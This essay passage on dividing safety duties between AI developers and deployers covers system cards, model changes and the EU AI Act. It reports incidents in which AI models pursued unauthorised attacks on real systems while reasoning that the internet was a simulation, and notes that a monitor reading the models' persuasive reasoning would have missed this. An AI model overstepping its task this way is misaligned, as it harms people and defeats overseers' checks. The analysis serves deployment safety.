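But an open connection doesn't explain why some models carried on after finding evidence that their targets were real. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their task. An engineer would record both causes, since either closing the connection or improving the models' behaviour might have prevented the harm.

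### What a deployer can learn about one model

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering its abilities, risks and test results. It is the closest common equivalent of the safety summary that a British defence contractor gives to integrators. The table compares the assumption record with what Anthropic has published about Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the incidents.

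| Subject | Published by Anthropic | What a deployer may rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | System card results on finding new software vulnerabilities | The model is a capable attacker, so its tools and network access need strict limits |
| Staying in scope | A severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of a simulated task whose only solution was out of scope | Limits enforced outside the model |
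| Surroundings | In reruns of its incident, it stopped only when the evidence of a real internet was unambiguous | Accurate instructions, but not hints |
| Written reasoning | A monitor that reads it would have missed the incident, because the reasoning was persuasive | Nothing, if it is the only check |
| Filters | Partners receive the model without the cyber safeguards that Claude Fable 5 has | Only filters that the deployer adds |
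| Wrong aircraft numbers | No rate for this squadron, whose records Anthropic has never seen | The integrator's own tests |

The 80% figure comes from a simulation designed to provoke this behaviour. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack a computer, so the figure isn't a forecast for a maintenance assistant. It is still a good reason for the integrator not to write "the model stays within its task" in the record without a control to support it.

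Another weakness is timing, because a developer normally writes a system card around a model's release. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. A deployer who read only the card would have missed the July report and the September revision. Anthropic is now setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns after release, but under a defence contract the integrator would want the developer to send each update to a named engineer.

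Usage policies mostly cover the other column of the record, what the developer expects of its customers. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibited certain uses and required a qualified professional to review some advice to consumers in fields such as law, healthcare and finance. A deployer can learn from such a rule that the developer expects a human check, but not how often the check will find an error. The squadron would still have to estimate that for torque values and aircraft numbers.

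### When the model changes

Replacing a model can change behaviour that the deployer's safeguards depend on. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This is an improvement, but it also shows that test results for one version are a poor guide to the next.

A safeguard can stop working when a model is replaced, even if the new model is better overall. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, short of giving it unambiguous evidence, did not meaningfully change its behaviour. The two experiments changed different things, so their results aren't directly comparable. But an integrator would be unwise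 to assume that a warning sentence that worked well on one model would work on another.

Developers usually announce a replacement. In its 2025 developer documentation, Anthropic described dated model names as fixed snapshots and promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. The squadron's contractor could easily repeat its 17 hours of simulated conversations in that time, but 60 days may be too short to update a safety case and have an acquisition executive accept the new risk.

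A model's output can also change while its name stays the same. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the computers and software that ran Anthropic's models in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Another corrupted some output from three models for several days. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made users' complaints hard to interpret.

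Checking the model's name would not have revealed any of this. The contractor could instead send a fixed set of questions with known answers every hour. If each request independently had a 16% chance of being affected, a set of 20 questions would include at least one affected request about 97% of the time. The real chance of noticing the problem is lower, because an affected request can still produce a correct answer, and all 20 might go to the same unaffected server.

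Filters and tool descriptions can also change separately from the model. The version entry in the record should therefore cover the model's name, the filters, the controller's instructions and the tool descriptions. It should also name a person on each side to send and receive notice of changes.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires part of this exchange. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that plan to build it into their systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider must keep this information up to date but can protect trade secrets. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

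The minimum contents under Annex XII include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the means needed to integrate the model, and how it interacts with outside hardware or software. This information would fill several gaps in the record. The list doesn't include error rates, response times or a notice period for changes, so a provider could supply every item without telling an integrator how often the model names the wrong aircraft.

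Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. It doesn't require negotiation, so a model developer could plausibly comply through standard terms if those terms specify the necessary help.

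The two duties have different dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Information for downstream providers (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before that date |
| Written agreements for high-risk uses listed in the Act (Article 25) | 2 December 2027 |
| Written agreements for high-risk AI in regulated products (Article 25) | 2 August 2028 |

The 2026 amendment set the last two dates and entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The written-agreement rule was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, so the delay means integrators of those systems have to rely on their own contracts for another 16 months.

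A power company that used an AI assistant as a safety component in running its network would eventually benefit from Article 25. The small repair firm probably wouldn't, because its assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as the squadron's assistant, so the air force would have to put equivalent duties in its contracts.

### Whether the deployer or the developer should answer for harm

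One argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it controls the connections. The developer doesn't know that aircraft 217 has a technician in its landing-gear bay, and can't decide whether the assistant may release a pressure test. The deployer can remove the tool, limit the account or put a fixed check in front of it. European law partly follows this reasoning. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the duties of its provider. The test incidents also support the argument, since Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

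But a deployer can control only what it knows about. The developer chose the training data, can examine the model's internals and can correct a fault for every customer at once. If Anthropic's own checks missed the recklessness in Mythos 5, the manager of a repair firm is unlikely to find it.

The developer may also be the only party with enough data to notice a rare fault. Suppose a model copies the wrong aircraft number once in 100,000 requests. At 40 releases a day, the squadron would see one error about every 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. A thousand similar customers would together see one about every two and a half days. The developer could spot the pattern if customers reported their errors or let it look at their data.

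A developer also keeps its share of the responsibility when it hires another company. Although Meta blamed Irregular's configuration, a U.S. Senate (2026) letter included questions about Meta's own containment, its monitoring and how it authorised reduced safeguards during testing. Similarly, Anthropic approached the repairs after its own incidents "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

That is a good attitude for a company fixing its own procedures, but a poor rule for dividing work, because two companies that each feel fully responsible can still both assume that the other has tested the connection. Each row of the record should instead go to whoever can control it. The deployer, or an integrator on its behalf, should be responsible for what the model can reach and for the checks on its requests. The developer should be responsible for the accuracy of what it publishes, for giving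 notice of changes and for faults that only it can find. Where both sides depend on the same fact, such as whether a connection is closed, one named person should test it and the other side should see the result before the work starts.

The repair firm can't impose this on a developer through standard terms. Its manager can still decide which tools to connect, and should leave out any that could hurt someone if the developer's column of the record is wrong.
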